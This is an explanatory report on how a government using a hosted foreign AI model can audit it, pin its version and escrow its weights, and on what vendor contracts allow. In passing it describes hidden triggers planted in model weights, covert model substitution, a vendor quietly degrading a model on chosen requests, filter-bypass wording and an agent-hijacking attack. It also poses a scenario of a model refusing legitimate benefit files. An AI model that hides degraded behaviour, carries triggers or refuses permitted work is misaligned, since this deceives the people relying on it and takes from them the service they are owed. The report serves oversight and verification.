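# Audit rights, escrow and pinned versions for foreign AI models: how a state can verify and fix the behaviour of a model it does not host

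## What a state depends on when it uses a hosted foreign model

Audit rights, pinned versions and model escrow are contract terms that give a customer some control over an AI model it does not run. Many leading language models (programs trained on very large amounts of text to answer written requests) are hosted, meaning that they run on the provider's machines and the customer only sends requests and receives answers. When a government uses a foreign provider's hosted model, a public service depends on a company that is bound by another country's law and can change the model or stop supplying it. In this report, the government or public body using the model is the buyer state, the company that develops the model or sells access to it is the vendor, and the government whose law binds the vendor is the home government.

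Few states can avoid the problem by buying from a domestic developer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China and 5 from South Korea, which ranked third. The count comes from a hand-picked database, so the exact numbers deserve less weight than the drop after second place. Computing power is at least as concentrated. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the share controlled by two countries at about 90%.

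Governments are spending heavily to reduce this dependence, and vendors now sell products meant to help. In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) surveyed the products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud division and OpenAI market as sovereign. They found real gains in domestic control over data and local deployment, but the products often changed the form of the dependence instead of ending it. Unless a state turns to open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run, it still has to check what its contract entitles it to.

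An imaginary benefits agency, in a country where no company trains leading-edge models, receives more claims than its staff can read promptly. It uses a hosted American model to sort case files into urgent, routine, incomplete and possible-fraud queues. Staff tested the model on several thousand old files that caseworkers had already sorted, and launched the system after judging the error rate acceptable. Most of what the agency knows about the model comes from that test. If the model later gets worse at spotting urgent cases, a family with no income waits for weeks in the routine queue, and the file will look normal.

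### One request, there and back

When a clerk opens a new claim, the agency controls everything until the request goes abroad. Its software adds the agency's own instructions to the text of the file, specifies the model and a few settings, and sends the request over an encrypted connection.

At the other end, software checks the agency's account and picks a group of servers. It may screen the request for forbidden content, and it may add instructions that the customer never sees. The servers then process the request using the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. The largest models have hundreds of billions of weights or more. Anyone who has the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model. The servers calculate how probable each possible next fragment of a word is, pick one, and repeat until the answer is complete. A further filter may check the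 answer. It is then sent back, typically with a field that names the model, and the agency's software moves the file to a queue.

The serving stack is everything around the weights that shapes a model's answers. It includes hidden instructions, filters, routing, numerical precision (how coarsely the machines round their arithmetic), the sampling settings that govern the choice among probable words, and the software that runs the model. A company can change the agency's results by changing the stack, even if the weights stay the same. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) compared commercial services that offered nominally the same model at different declared precision. Telling two services apart by the text of their answers to eight queries scored 1.00 for the Chinese model Qwen3-235B and 0.67 for DeepSeek-V3.2, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Each service belonged to a different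 provider, so precision alone may not explain the differences. The cause hardly matters to a customer, who could get different answers under the same model name.

If the agency buys directly from the developer, the developer controls the weights and the serving stack, but another firm usually owns the machines. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI and Anthropic rent the great majority of their computing power, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

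The agency may prefer to buy through a cloud reseller it already has a contract with. In that case, who can change what depends on the reseller, and sometimes on the model.

On Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, Amazon runs the model. AWS's *Data protection* describes how Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that Amazon owns and the developer cannot enter. The developer therefore cannot alter the running copy and, by default, does not see prompts or answers. For certain models, however, AWS requires customers to let it share their data with the developer.

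Microsoft likewise hosts OpenAI's models itself, separately from OpenAI's own services, and filters prompts and answers. If a customer chooses a "Global" deployment, Microsoft may process its requests in any region where it runs the model.

Claude, Anthropic's model, is sold in the same Microsoft catalogue on different terms. The customer gets one Microsoft invoice and can have the model run in Microsoft's data centres, but Anthropic operates it, as its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry is now generally available* states. InfoQ (2026) quotes a practitioner, Gregor Beuster, who expected this to "ruffle some feathers in German enterprise" because companies find it much easier to approve OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud. That preference makes sense for a firm that has already vetted Microsoft, but having Microsoft as the operator does little for a buyer state worried about the US government,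 because both companies are American. Chavez (2026), in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, points out that under the US CLOUD Act the authorities can compel any provider within American jurisdiction to hand over records it controls, wherever they are stored.

### Four risks

The agency's most likely risk is that the model starts to answer differently under the same name, without notice to the customer. This can happen without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three faults in the company's serving stack in August and September 2025. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer texts, and affected 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour. Another caused Thai or Chinese characters to appear in answers to English questions. The third was a compiler bug that could drop the most probable next word from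 consideration. The misrouting also affected customers who used the model through resellers, but at lower rates. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's cloud.

Users began to complain about the faults in early August, but Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. Its own evaluations had missed the damage, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic states that it never lowers quality to save capacity, and nothing in its account suggests otherwise. If the company that built the system needed weeks to find the faults, a benefits agency monitoring its queues would probably have attributed them to a series of unusual case files.

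Model substitution means serving a different or altered model under the name of the one promised. Providers do this to save money, since smaller models cost less to run. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on detecting the practice, describes a partial form in which the provider answers only a fraction of requests with the cheaper model and bills for the advertised one. If the agency sorts a thousand files a day and a tenth of them go to a weaker model, a hundred claimants a day get worse sorting, but the agency cannot detect the substitution from any single answer.

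It is unclear how often providers substitute a different model for the one they advertise. *AgentProv* (2026) cites an earlier test that flagged 11 of 31 commercial services for Meta's Llama models because their answers followed a different statistical pattern. A flag does not prove substitution, however. *AgentProv* itself shows that a provider's hidden instructions can make an honest service look like a substitute, and a change of precision may do the same. The figure also excludes developers serving their own closed models. Outsiders have no copy of those models' weights to compare against, so the lack of findings is little evidence that substitution does not occur.

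Providers sometimes disclose that they have switched models. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that safety filters on several Claude models can decline a request. If the customer has set up a fallback, another Claude model answers and the response names it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes a similar arrangement for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, in which requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work went to the less capable GPT-5.2 and the logs showed which model had replied. This is workable for the agency if its software reads the field that names the model, but the agency still has to trust the provider to fill in that field accurately.

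If a model's behaviour is hidden from the start, users have no change to notice. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its 319-page system card (the document in which a developer describes a model's testing and safeguards) disclosed measures to "limit Claude's effectiveness" on requests for help in building frontier language models. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the passage at length. The answers gave users no sign that their requests had triggered these measures. After complaints, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong tradeoff", apologised and promised to make the safeguard visible. A second Fortune (2026) article reported that flagged requests would now fall back openly to an older model, Opus 4.8.

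That restriction would not have affected a benefits agency, and Anthropic had put it in writing. The case shows only that a vendor can ship a model that performs worse on a chosen subject with no sign of this in its answers. Training can also build such behaviour into the model's weights by teaching it to act differently when it meets a particular phrase or situation. The agency's several thousand old files would expose this only if some of them contained the trigger.

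The most obvious risk is losing the service. A vendor may retire the model, close the agency's account or go bankrupt. Its home government may also force it to suspend access. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* reports that a US export directive led Anthropic to suspend two models for all customers in June 2026.

### Three rights

An audit right is a contractual or legal right to inspect a supplier's systems, records or model, in person or through a third party. The agency might use it to send a technical team to query the model under conditions the agency chooses, or to read the vendor's log of changes.

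A pinned version is a dated snapshot of a model that the customer can name in each request and that the vendor says it will leave unchanged until retirement. Without a pin, the agency's requests may go to whichever model the vendor currently sells under a family name, and the vendor can replace that model overnight.

In model escrow, the provider deposits the weights and supporting material with a third party, who hands them to the buyer if an agreed event occurs, such as insolvency or the end of service. The contract calls such an event a release condition. Software customers have long used escrow for source code, the human-readable text of a program. A large model's deposit is useful only to a buyer with the machines to run it.

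| Right | Risk it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Audit right | Behaviour hidden from the start, as far as the inspectors' access and methods reach; model substitution, if they can show that the model they inspected is the one in service | Quiet changes after the inspection; withdrawal |
| Pinned version | Quiet change through new weights | Quiet change through the serving stack; substitution, since the vendor itself vouches for the label; hidden behaviour, which the pin preserves; withdrawal |
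| Model escrow | Withdrawal, if the buyer can run the copy | Quiet change and substitution while the service lasts; hidden behaviour, which comes with the copy |

The table reflects three separate aims that public debate tends to group together as "control". Verification means finding out how a model behaves, pinning means keeping that behaviour the same, and continuity means ensuring that a model remains available. The agency could easily achieve one without the others. Its launch test verified the model's behaviour, within limits, on one day. If it had pinned the version without testing it, it would have locked in behaviour it did not understand. A service without outages provides continuity even if the vendor replaces the underlying model every month.

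These aims can also conflict. Vendors retire old snapshots, so an agency that ties its procedures to one will eventually lose the model it tested. Always taking the newest version avoids this problem, but the agency then has to repeat its test at every change or it will no longer know what it is using.

States bargaining over foreign AI can face the same split on a larger scale. Chavez describes the Trump administration's offer of "sovereign AI" to partner countries as control at the point of deployment, in which the partner decides how to configure the system and which rules govern its use. As of February 2026, the offer did not guarantee uninterrupted access to the most advanced American systems, and it included no exit or portability rights that would let a partner carry on if US policy changed. Under those terms, the benefits agency could decide which files and instructions to give the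 model, but it would have no assurance that the model would be available for next year's claims.

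## What vendors' standard contracts provide

A public body can accept a vendor's standard terms without negotiation. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bind a customer once it agrees to them online or first uses the service, and OpenAI also treats use of its services as agreement. Both companies make detailed promises about the customer's data but far fewer about the model. Neither lets customers inspect the model, promises to keep its behaviour the same, or provides a copy when the service ends.

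OpenAI's agreement took effect on 31 May 2025, according to *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a notice on the company's developer forum. A version dated 1 January 2026 has since replaced it. *OpenAI Business Terms*, a page from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, quotes clauses from the newer version on leaving, refunds and excluded damages that match the older text. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms* dates Anthropic's terms to 17 June 2025. The US government has bargained for more than either standard text offers. On 30 April 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys for federal agencies, approved a modified version of OpenAI's agreement.

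| Term | OpenAI, standard | Anthropic, standard | OpenAI, US federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 31 May 2025; replaced 1 January 2026 | 17 June 2025, according to ConductAtlas | Approved 30 April 2026 |
| Audit | Security reports; handling of personal data | Security reports; data-protection controls | Same as standard |
| Notice of model changes | Only if an update materially reduces functionality | None | Government must consent to a material reduction |
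| Grounds for suspension | Legal requirement, customer's breach, security emergency | Legal bar, customer's breach, security risk, higher costs, loss of a supplier | Legal requirement, security emergency; disputes procedure for alleged breaches |
| Vendor may leave without customer's fault | Only over an infringement claim | On 30 days' notice, or at once if law forbids service | Only over an infringement claim |
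| Warranty | Service matches OpenAI's documentation | None on quality | Service matches OpenAI's documentation |
| Liability cap | Previous 12 months' fees, with exceptions | Previous 12 months' fees, with exceptions | Same cap, with further exceptions such as fraud |
| Governing law | Irish for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK; Californian elsewhere | Same as OpenAI | US federal |
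| Limits on testing | No reverse engineering or bypassing of safeguards | No reverse engineering, or helping others to do it | Same as standard |

### What the customer may audit

An OpenAI customer may ask once a year for the latest report by an independent auditor on the company's security policies and controls. Anthropic offers a similar document, a SOC 2 Type II report, in which an outside auditor assesses how a company's controls worked over a period of months. The benefits agency could learn from such a report whether the vendor restricts staff access to customer data, but not how well the model spots urgent claims. A certificate under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, has the same limitation.

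Each company's separate addendum on personal data also lets customers send in their own auditors. OpenAI (2025) allows these audits only as far as data protection law requires, once a year and at the customer's expense. The audit must be necessary to confirm that OpenAI is processing personal data as agreed. Where the law permits, OpenAI may provide a summary of existing reports instead. Any results are OpenAI's confidential information, so an agency that found a problem could not freely warn other governments.

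Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* (2025) gives the customer slightly broader audit rights. The customer may audit the company's "applicable controls" as well as its compliance with the addendum, and may audit again within twelve months if there are signs of non-compliance. The two sides must agree on the scope beforehand, and the customer may use the results only to meet its regulatory audit requirements or confirm compliance.

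Neither company's standard terms offer a better route to a log of changes than the list of security measures attached to Anthropic's addendum. The list includes procedures to "test, approve, and monitor all changes" to technology that processes customer data. The servers running Claude process customer data, so an auditor could reasonably ask for records of what changed on them and when. Anthropic could answer that the list concerns only security, and in any case Anthropic must agree to the audit's scope. Even with full cooperation, the records might show only that someone approved a change, not how it affected the model's answers.

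### Changes to the model

OpenAI may update its services as it likes. If an update materially reduces their functionality, OpenAI must notify the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract on thirty days' notice. This right does not apply to features in testing. Anthropic's terms do not require it to announce changes to a model, but it commits to emailing customers when it changes the terms.

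Google appears to give longer notice of changes that break customers' existing software. ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms* lists a twelve-month notice period for these "backwards-incompatible" changes to an API, the interface through which a customer's software sends requests. Such a promise would probably not cover a change in how a model answers, because the model would still accept the same requests in the same format.

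OpenAI's warranty may support version pinning better than its update clause does. The company warrants that its services will match its documentation "in all material respects", and it defines documentation to include whatever it makes publicly available. If a public page states that a dated model version will stay fixed until its retirement, a customer could argue that altering the version breaches the warranty. However, OpenAI can revise its own documentation.

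Anthropic gives no comparable warranty. The documents it lists as making up the whole agreement include its usage policy, price page and data addendum, but not its technical documentation. An agency that relied on a statement about model versions in that documentation would have trouble enforcing it as a contractual promise.

Customers can do more to keep the legal terms from changing. If OpenAI and a customer have both signed an order form, later changes to the agreement generally do not affect that order, except where the law requires them. The order form also takes precedence over every other document in the contract, so it is the natural place for any promise the agency negotiates. Anthropic may change its terms on thirty days' notice, or immediately in response to a change in law.

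### When the service stops

OpenAI commits itself for the period on the order form, but may end the agreement early if the customer commits a serious breach or becomes insolvent, or if OpenAI cannot otherwise resolve a claim that the service infringes someone's rights. Anthropic may end the agreement for any reason on thirty days' notice. That leaves an agency little time to choose a replacement, test it on several thousand old files and connect it to its case system.

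A suspension can take effect faster. Both companies may suspend a customer who breaks their rules, or when the law prevents them from providing the service. Anthropic may also suspend service if it reasonably believes that its services are at risk or under attack, if serving the customer would materially raise its costs, or if one of its suppliers cuts it off. The last condition matters because Anthropic rents most of its computing power. Anthropic will make reasonable efforts to give notice and restore access, but it accepts no liability for the consequences.

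Neither company owes compensation when a government forbids the service. OpenAI's terms list "governmental action" among the events beyond its control that excuse it from performing. Anthropic may suspend or end service as soon as it reasonably believes the law prohibits providing it. When the US export directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models, a customer on these terms would have had no contractual claim for the interruption.

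Choosing European law does little to change this. A Spanish agency buying from Anthropic contracts with an Irish subsidiary, under Irish law, and takes disputes to a single arbitrator in Dublin. Those terms determine how the contract is interpreted and who hears a claim, but the American parent is still subject to American orders. Anthropic's right to suspend also refers to "applicable law", which is a wider term than the law governing the contract.

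Both vendors also restrict use to countries they support. Under OpenAI's agreement, its list of supported countries may change, and use from outside a listed country can lead to suspension. A buyer state could therefore lose permission to use the service, without breaching the agreement, if OpenAI removed it from the list on its web page.

Customers lose access when their agreement ends. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) also require them to delete any OpenAI software installed on their own machines. A state that wants escrow would need a separate agreement.

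OpenAI generally forbids customers to train competing models on its models' answers, but it makes an exception for models that categorise or organise data, as long as the customer does not distribute or sell them. The benefits agency could therefore prepare for a cutoff by saving several months of files, with the queue the hosted model assigned to each, and using them to train a small sorting model that runs on its own computers. The small model would repeat some of the large one's mistakes and would probably be worse at unusual cases, but it would still work after a cutoff. Anthropic forbids training "competing AI models" and makes no such exception, so the agency would want written confirmation that an in-house sorter does not compete.

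### The refused files

Suppose the model begins to refuse files in which claimants describe violence at home, perhaps because the vendor has tightened a filter. It now refuses 40 of the agency's 1,000 daily files instead of assigning them to a queue, and staff have to sort them by hand.

If the agency buys from OpenAI, it can argue that an update has materially reduced the service. But its five days to respond start when OpenAI's notice arrives, and OpenAI may not consider a stricter filter that affects 4% of one customer's files a material reduction. In that case OpenAI will send no notice, and the agency will have to argue that OpenAI should have sent one.

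Leaving may also be expensive. If the agency committed to spend a minimum amount, it must pay the unpaid part immediately on termination, unless it leaves "for cause". Leaving under the update clause may not count as "for cause", because that clause does not require a breach by OpenAI.

The warranty gives the agency a better case if the refusals contradict a statement in OpenAI's documentation, such as a published list of what the filter blocks that does not include accounts of domestic violence. The agency could then send written notice of a material breach, and if OpenAI did not fix the problem within thirty days, the agency could terminate the contract for cause. Without such a statement, the claim is weak, because OpenAI expressly declines to guarantee that it will correct defects or that the service will meet a customer's requirements.

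Anthropic's terms give the agency no comparable claim. The company provides its service "as is" and leaves the customer to judge whether the answers suit its purpose. However, the agency can end the agreement at any time by giving notice, which may be more useful than a lawsuit it might not win.

At an imagined price of five cents a file, a thousand files a day for 250 working days would cost $12,500 a year. For an ordinary breach, that is the most the agency could recover from either company. If a clerk spends fifteen minutes on each of the forty files refused each day, the refusals add ten hours of work a day. At $30 an hour, the extra labour would exceed the cap in about two months. The cap is low because the model is cheap, and any price cut would lower it further.

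Even if its losses are below the cap, the agency might not recover the clerks' wages. Anthropic excludes the cost of buying substitute goods or services. OpenAI excludes indirect losses but doesn't mention substitutes, so the agency could argue that the wages were a direct result of the breach.

OpenAI's agreement rules out rights for third parties, so it gives nothing to the families whose claims were delayed. It also requires customers to cover the cost of third-party claims related to the applications they build, so if a family sued OpenAI over a delay, the agency could end up paying. Anthropic requires less of its customers, who must cover claims about the data they supplied and about uses that break its rules.

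The agency should check its own compliance before it complains. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) forbid automating "high-stakes decisions" in essential government services without human review. Even if a caseworker eventually reads every file, OpenAI could regard sorting the queue as a high-stakes decision, because it determines who waits for weeks. OpenAI would then have grounds for suspension.

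### Investigating without breaching the contract

The agency will probably resend old files and vary the wording to find out what causes the refusals. Neither company's standard terms prohibit a customer from running its own test set, and the agency ran one before launch.

The risk begins when the tests probe the system behind the answers. OpenAI forbids customers to bypass "protective measures or safety mitigations". A clerk who discovers that replacing one word gets the files through, and then uses the replacement daily, may have broken this rule. OpenAI also treats any attempt to discover the "underlying components" of its services as reverse engineering. A test of whether the vendor has swapped one model for another comes close to fitting that description, although the agency could reply that it was only checking what it had bought.

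Anthropic forbids reverse engineering without defining it, and also forbids supporting anyone else's attempt, so an agency that hires a university laboratory to do the testing may still breach the contract. OpenAI's definition includes an exception where the ban conflicts with applicable law. A state could rely on this exception if it gave its public bodies a legal right to test the systems they buy, a right that private customers cannot create for themselves.

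OpenAI's agreement normally protects each side from claims for indirect losses. A customer who breaches the usage restrictions loses this protection, but OpenAI keeps it even when an update disrupts a customer's work. An arbitrator might well accept that careful testing is legitimate, but OpenAI and Anthropic can both suspend access before any ruling, and Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that the customer has broken the restrictions. An agency planning anything beyond ordinary test files should get written permission before it starts.

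### Buying through a reseller

Some resellers only handle the sale. Carahsoft, which sells technology to American public bodies, takes federal agencies' orders and payments for Claude, but under the terms of those sales, each agency's contract for the service is with Anthropic.

Different terms apply when a cloud company runs the model. Anthropic's *How do I view and sign your Data Processing Addendum (DPA)?* states that when customers reach Claude through another platform, that platform's terms govern their use. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* name Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI as platforms that host and manage Claude. Anthropic takes no responsibility for either platform and warns that changes to them may materially affect the customer.

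If the refusals began on Bedrock, the agency would first have to find out who caused them. Amazon could examine its own filters and settings. If Anthropic's training of Claude was the cause, Amazon could pass on a complaint but could not retrain the model. Amazon controls the running copy, which Anthropic cannot access, so it could keep a promise to leave that copy unchanged. But it could keep a promise to continue offering Claude only for as long as its own agreement with Anthropic allows.

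The developer's restrictions can still apply to the buyer. Anthropic (2024) wrote separate terms for Vertex customers with the same ban on reverse engineering, and a copy of its terms for Bedrock customers also includes the ban. An agency can therefore have obligations to two companies, neither of which has promised that the model will keep sorting the agency's files.

Anthropic may retain and review what customers send to and receive from models it designates as "Covered Models", even on cloud platforms. This overrides any earlier promise not to keep the data, so an agency that chose Bedrock for privacy would need to check whether each model is covered before using it.

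Contract terms are harder for an agency to see when it buys through a reseller. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* state that, for public-sector partners, the governing terms include the agreement under which Google authorised the partner to resell access, so an agency buying from such a partner may depend on a contract it did not sign.

### What the US government obtained

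The federal version of OpenAI's agreement shows that the company is willing to limit its right to make changes. The government must expressly consent before any material reduction in its service takes effect, and both parties must sign any material change to the agreement. If OpenAI discontinues something the government has paid for, it refunds the unused part. The federal version also omits the clause that made unpaid minimum spending due immediately and the customer's duty to cover OpenAI's costs when third parties sue.

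Federal buyers also have a stronger position in a dispute. US federal law replaces Californian law, and the government's own disputes procedure replaces private arbitration. OpenAI must also keep performing the contract while a dispute is pending. That last term might be the most valuable one for the benefits agency, because it could argue about the refused files without fearing that the vendor would drop it as a customer.

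The consent clause would help with the refused files only if they amounted to a "material reduction", which the agreement does not define. A vendor can also honour the clause more easily if it can separate government users from other users. OpenAI has a separate environment for customers who need FedRAMP, the federal security approval for cloud services. It runs that environment's models inside the United States and warns that new features may arrive there late.

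Federal buyers still face several of the standard limits. Audit rights still cover only security reports and the handling of personal data, and the limits on testing are unchanged. Liability is still capped at twelve months' payments, with added exceptions for fraud and for injury or death caused by negligence. OpenAI may still suspend the service when the law requires it, which is a smaller concern for the US government than for a foreign buyer because the law in question is mostly US law.

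A buyer state can cite the federal text in its own negotiations. Some of the wording would suit another government, since the addendum refers to federal law "or other law applicable to Customer", though OpenAI may have had American states and cities in mind. Order forms can contain promises that override all other terms, but they are harder to learn from because the approved federal text does not include the ones that individual agencies sign. OpenAI's standard agreement and the federal version both forbid either side from making public statements about the agreement without written permission, so a state that wins better terms may need the vendor's permission to tell other governments about them.

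## What an auditor can learn with different kinds of access

A customer that wants to examine a model has to negotiate for the right, because neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's standard terms include it. Suppose the benefits agency succeeds, and its order form lets an independent team audit the model that sorts its files. If the team can only put questions to the model and read its answers, it can measure how often the model makes ordinary mistakes. The team needs access to the vendor's machines, records and staff to learn why the model makes those mistakes, or how it behaves in situations nobody thought to test.

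### The steps of an audit

The agency and its auditor first turn their worries into claims that a test could disprove. "The model is fair" is too vague to test, so they might instead claim that "the model puts at least 95% of urgent files in the urgent queue, whatever the claimant's nationality". They also have to define what they are testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of leading AI developers, warns against testing one configuration and drawing conclusions about another. The agency's audit should therefore cover the serving stack as well as the weights.

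The contract has to list what the auditor may see, for how long and on whose machines. Brundage and colleagues also propose that the vendor promise not to read, keep or train on the auditor's tests without consent. A vendor that had seen the agency's test files could train the model to sort exactly those files correctly.

Before running any tests, the auditor writes down the measures and pass marks so that nobody can adjust them to suit the results. The vendor can correct factual errors in a draft of the findings, but the auditor decides the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues would let the auditor count an unjustified refusal of access against the vendor, as financial auditors do.

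The order form also needs a remedy, or the agency will be able to find a problem but not act on it. The form could give the vendor thirty days to fix a failure and let the agency end the contract without paying the rest of its minimum spend if the model fails a retest. The retest should use the whole set of files, because a change that improves results on one kind of claim can worsen them on another.

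Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks. They want each report to state the model version and settings it depends on, and to lapse when those change materially. The agency might order a full audit every year and a shorter one after each announced change. It would also need statistical monitoring between audits to detect unannounced changes.

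### Questions and answers only

With black-box access, the auditor sends files and reads the answers, as any customer can, though ideally with permission to test aggressively and a high limit on requests. This works well for common behaviour. For example, the auditor can run the agency's old files through the model to estimate its error rate. To test for bias, the auditor can send pairs of files that differ only in the claimant's name or home town. If the model's choice of queue differs consistently across many pairs, that detail is affecting the result.

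A test that finds no failures only puts an upper limit on how often they occur. Suppose the auditor sends 5,000 files and never sees a particular failure. If the failure's true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^5000, which falls below 5% when *p* is above about 0.06%. The auditor can therefore rule out higher rates with 95% confidence. But the agency handles 250,000 files a year, so a failure rate just under 0.06% would still affect about 150 of them.

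Finding a rare trigger this way is much harder. If one request in a million contains the phrase that sets off a hidden behaviour, the chance that *n* random requests include it at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^*n*. A 5,000-file test would have about a 0.5% chance of including the trigger, and a 95% chance would require about three million files. Testing that many at five cents each would cost $150,000, and the agency would take twelve years to receive that many real claims.

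The auditor might also hit the trigger without noticing. If the model normally missorts 5% of files, three million tests will produce about 150,000 errors, and the one caused by the trigger may look like the rest. Anyone who knows the trigger can use it deliberately. For example, a fraudster who knew a phrase that kept files out of the possible-fraud queue could put it in every claim.

An auditor who can guess well where to look needs far fewer requests. If the auditor suspects that the trigger is an employer's name, and one in a thousand of its targeted requests contains the right name, about 3,000 requests give a 95% chance of including it at least once. But black-box access offers few clues for making that guess. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a paper from the British defence think tank RUSI, notes that evaluators'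 own biases shape the inputs they write and that they can try only a limited number. It also cites other researchers' argument that black-box analysis can misidentify which part of an input caused the answer.

### Two governments test a Chinese model

In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but only for its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their results on 23 July and updated them on 12 August. According to CAISI (2026), the way Kimi K3 was hosted limited them to a selection of tests.

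One test was ExploitBench, a public set of 41 recent security flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model tries to produce increasingly serious results, from a crash to running any code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at cyberattacks a month earlier. The top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Kimi K3 never reached the most serious result, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 flaws.

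The institutes also ran "The Last Ones", a simulated company network with about 20 machines. An attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each attempt had a limit of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws exploited to run any code | 0 of 41 | Not given | 20 of 41 on average |
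| Average step reached in the network, of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | Not given | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes concluded that the model could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own if told to and given a way in.

CAISI calls the results preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber score rests on ExploitBench alone, so it has a wider margin of error than the other models' scores. The simulated network had no active defenders, did not penalise actions that would set off alarms, and deliberately included a path for the attacker. The samples were also small, so zero successes in 41 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7% on similar flaws, and one success in ten attempts is compatible with a rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

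The institutes tested the American models with their safeguards disabled, so the comparison does not reflect what customers normally get, as Woodward and Rogoyski point out. An ordinary user might get more help with an attack from Kimi K3 than from a stronger American model that refuses.

The scores might also have been higher with a budget of a billion tokens instead of 100 million. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports an AISI warning from that same month that low-budget tests can make a model look less capable than it is.

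The assessment gives a buyer state good evidence about one dangerous ability. But the institutes did not look for hidden behaviour, and the benefits agency could not use the results to judge how well Kimi K3 sorts claims.

### Token probabilities and disabled safeguards

With more cooperation from the vendor, an auditor can see the probabilities behind each answer. Suppose the model gives one file a 52% probability of "routine" and 48% of "urgent". When the auditor changes the claimant's nationality, "urgent" drops to 30%. If the software always picks the more probable queue, the file is routine both times, and an auditor who sees only the answers finds no difference. An auditor who sees the probabilities can tell that nationality matters and would have changed the queue for a slightly more urgent file.

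The vendor can also supply a version with its safeguards disabled. The agency could use it to find out why the model refuses forty files a day. If the model sorts them with the filters off, the filters are the cause and someone can adjust them. If it still refuses, the cause is probably its training or hidden instructions. For a model on Amazon's Bedrock, the result would help the agency decide whether to complain to Amazon or seek a fix from Anthropic.

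State institutes usually want safeguards off because they are trying to measure the most harm a model could do, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have completed the task. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. In May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before release and allow work in classified environments. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

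AISI has had similarly deep access. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, OpenAI gave AISI "helpful-only" models, which lack the usual refusals, and let it read the reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's biological-weapons safeguards, and OpenAI made fixes in response. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. Combined with a technique for hijacking the agent, the flaws allowed an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

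The British access depends on the companies' consent. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in July 2026 that AISI was getting early access to the main models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that this had not happened with an Anthropic model before. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a week earlier.

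Later that month, the White House asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Britain announced in October that it would keep its early access, but Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). If even the best-funded institute can lose access at a few weeks' notice, a smaller state should get its testing rights into a contract. It also needs its own tests, because a model that is no help with weapons may still sort benefit claims badly.

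### Weights and internal activity

White-box access lets the auditor study what happens inside the model. As a model processes a request, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. A tool called a sparse autoencoder can separate these into features, many of which become active for a recognisable subject or kind of text. If a feature connected with one employer's name strongly affects which queue the model assigns, the auditor knows what to test next. The auditor can also train a copy of the model further to see whether it has abilities it did not show before.

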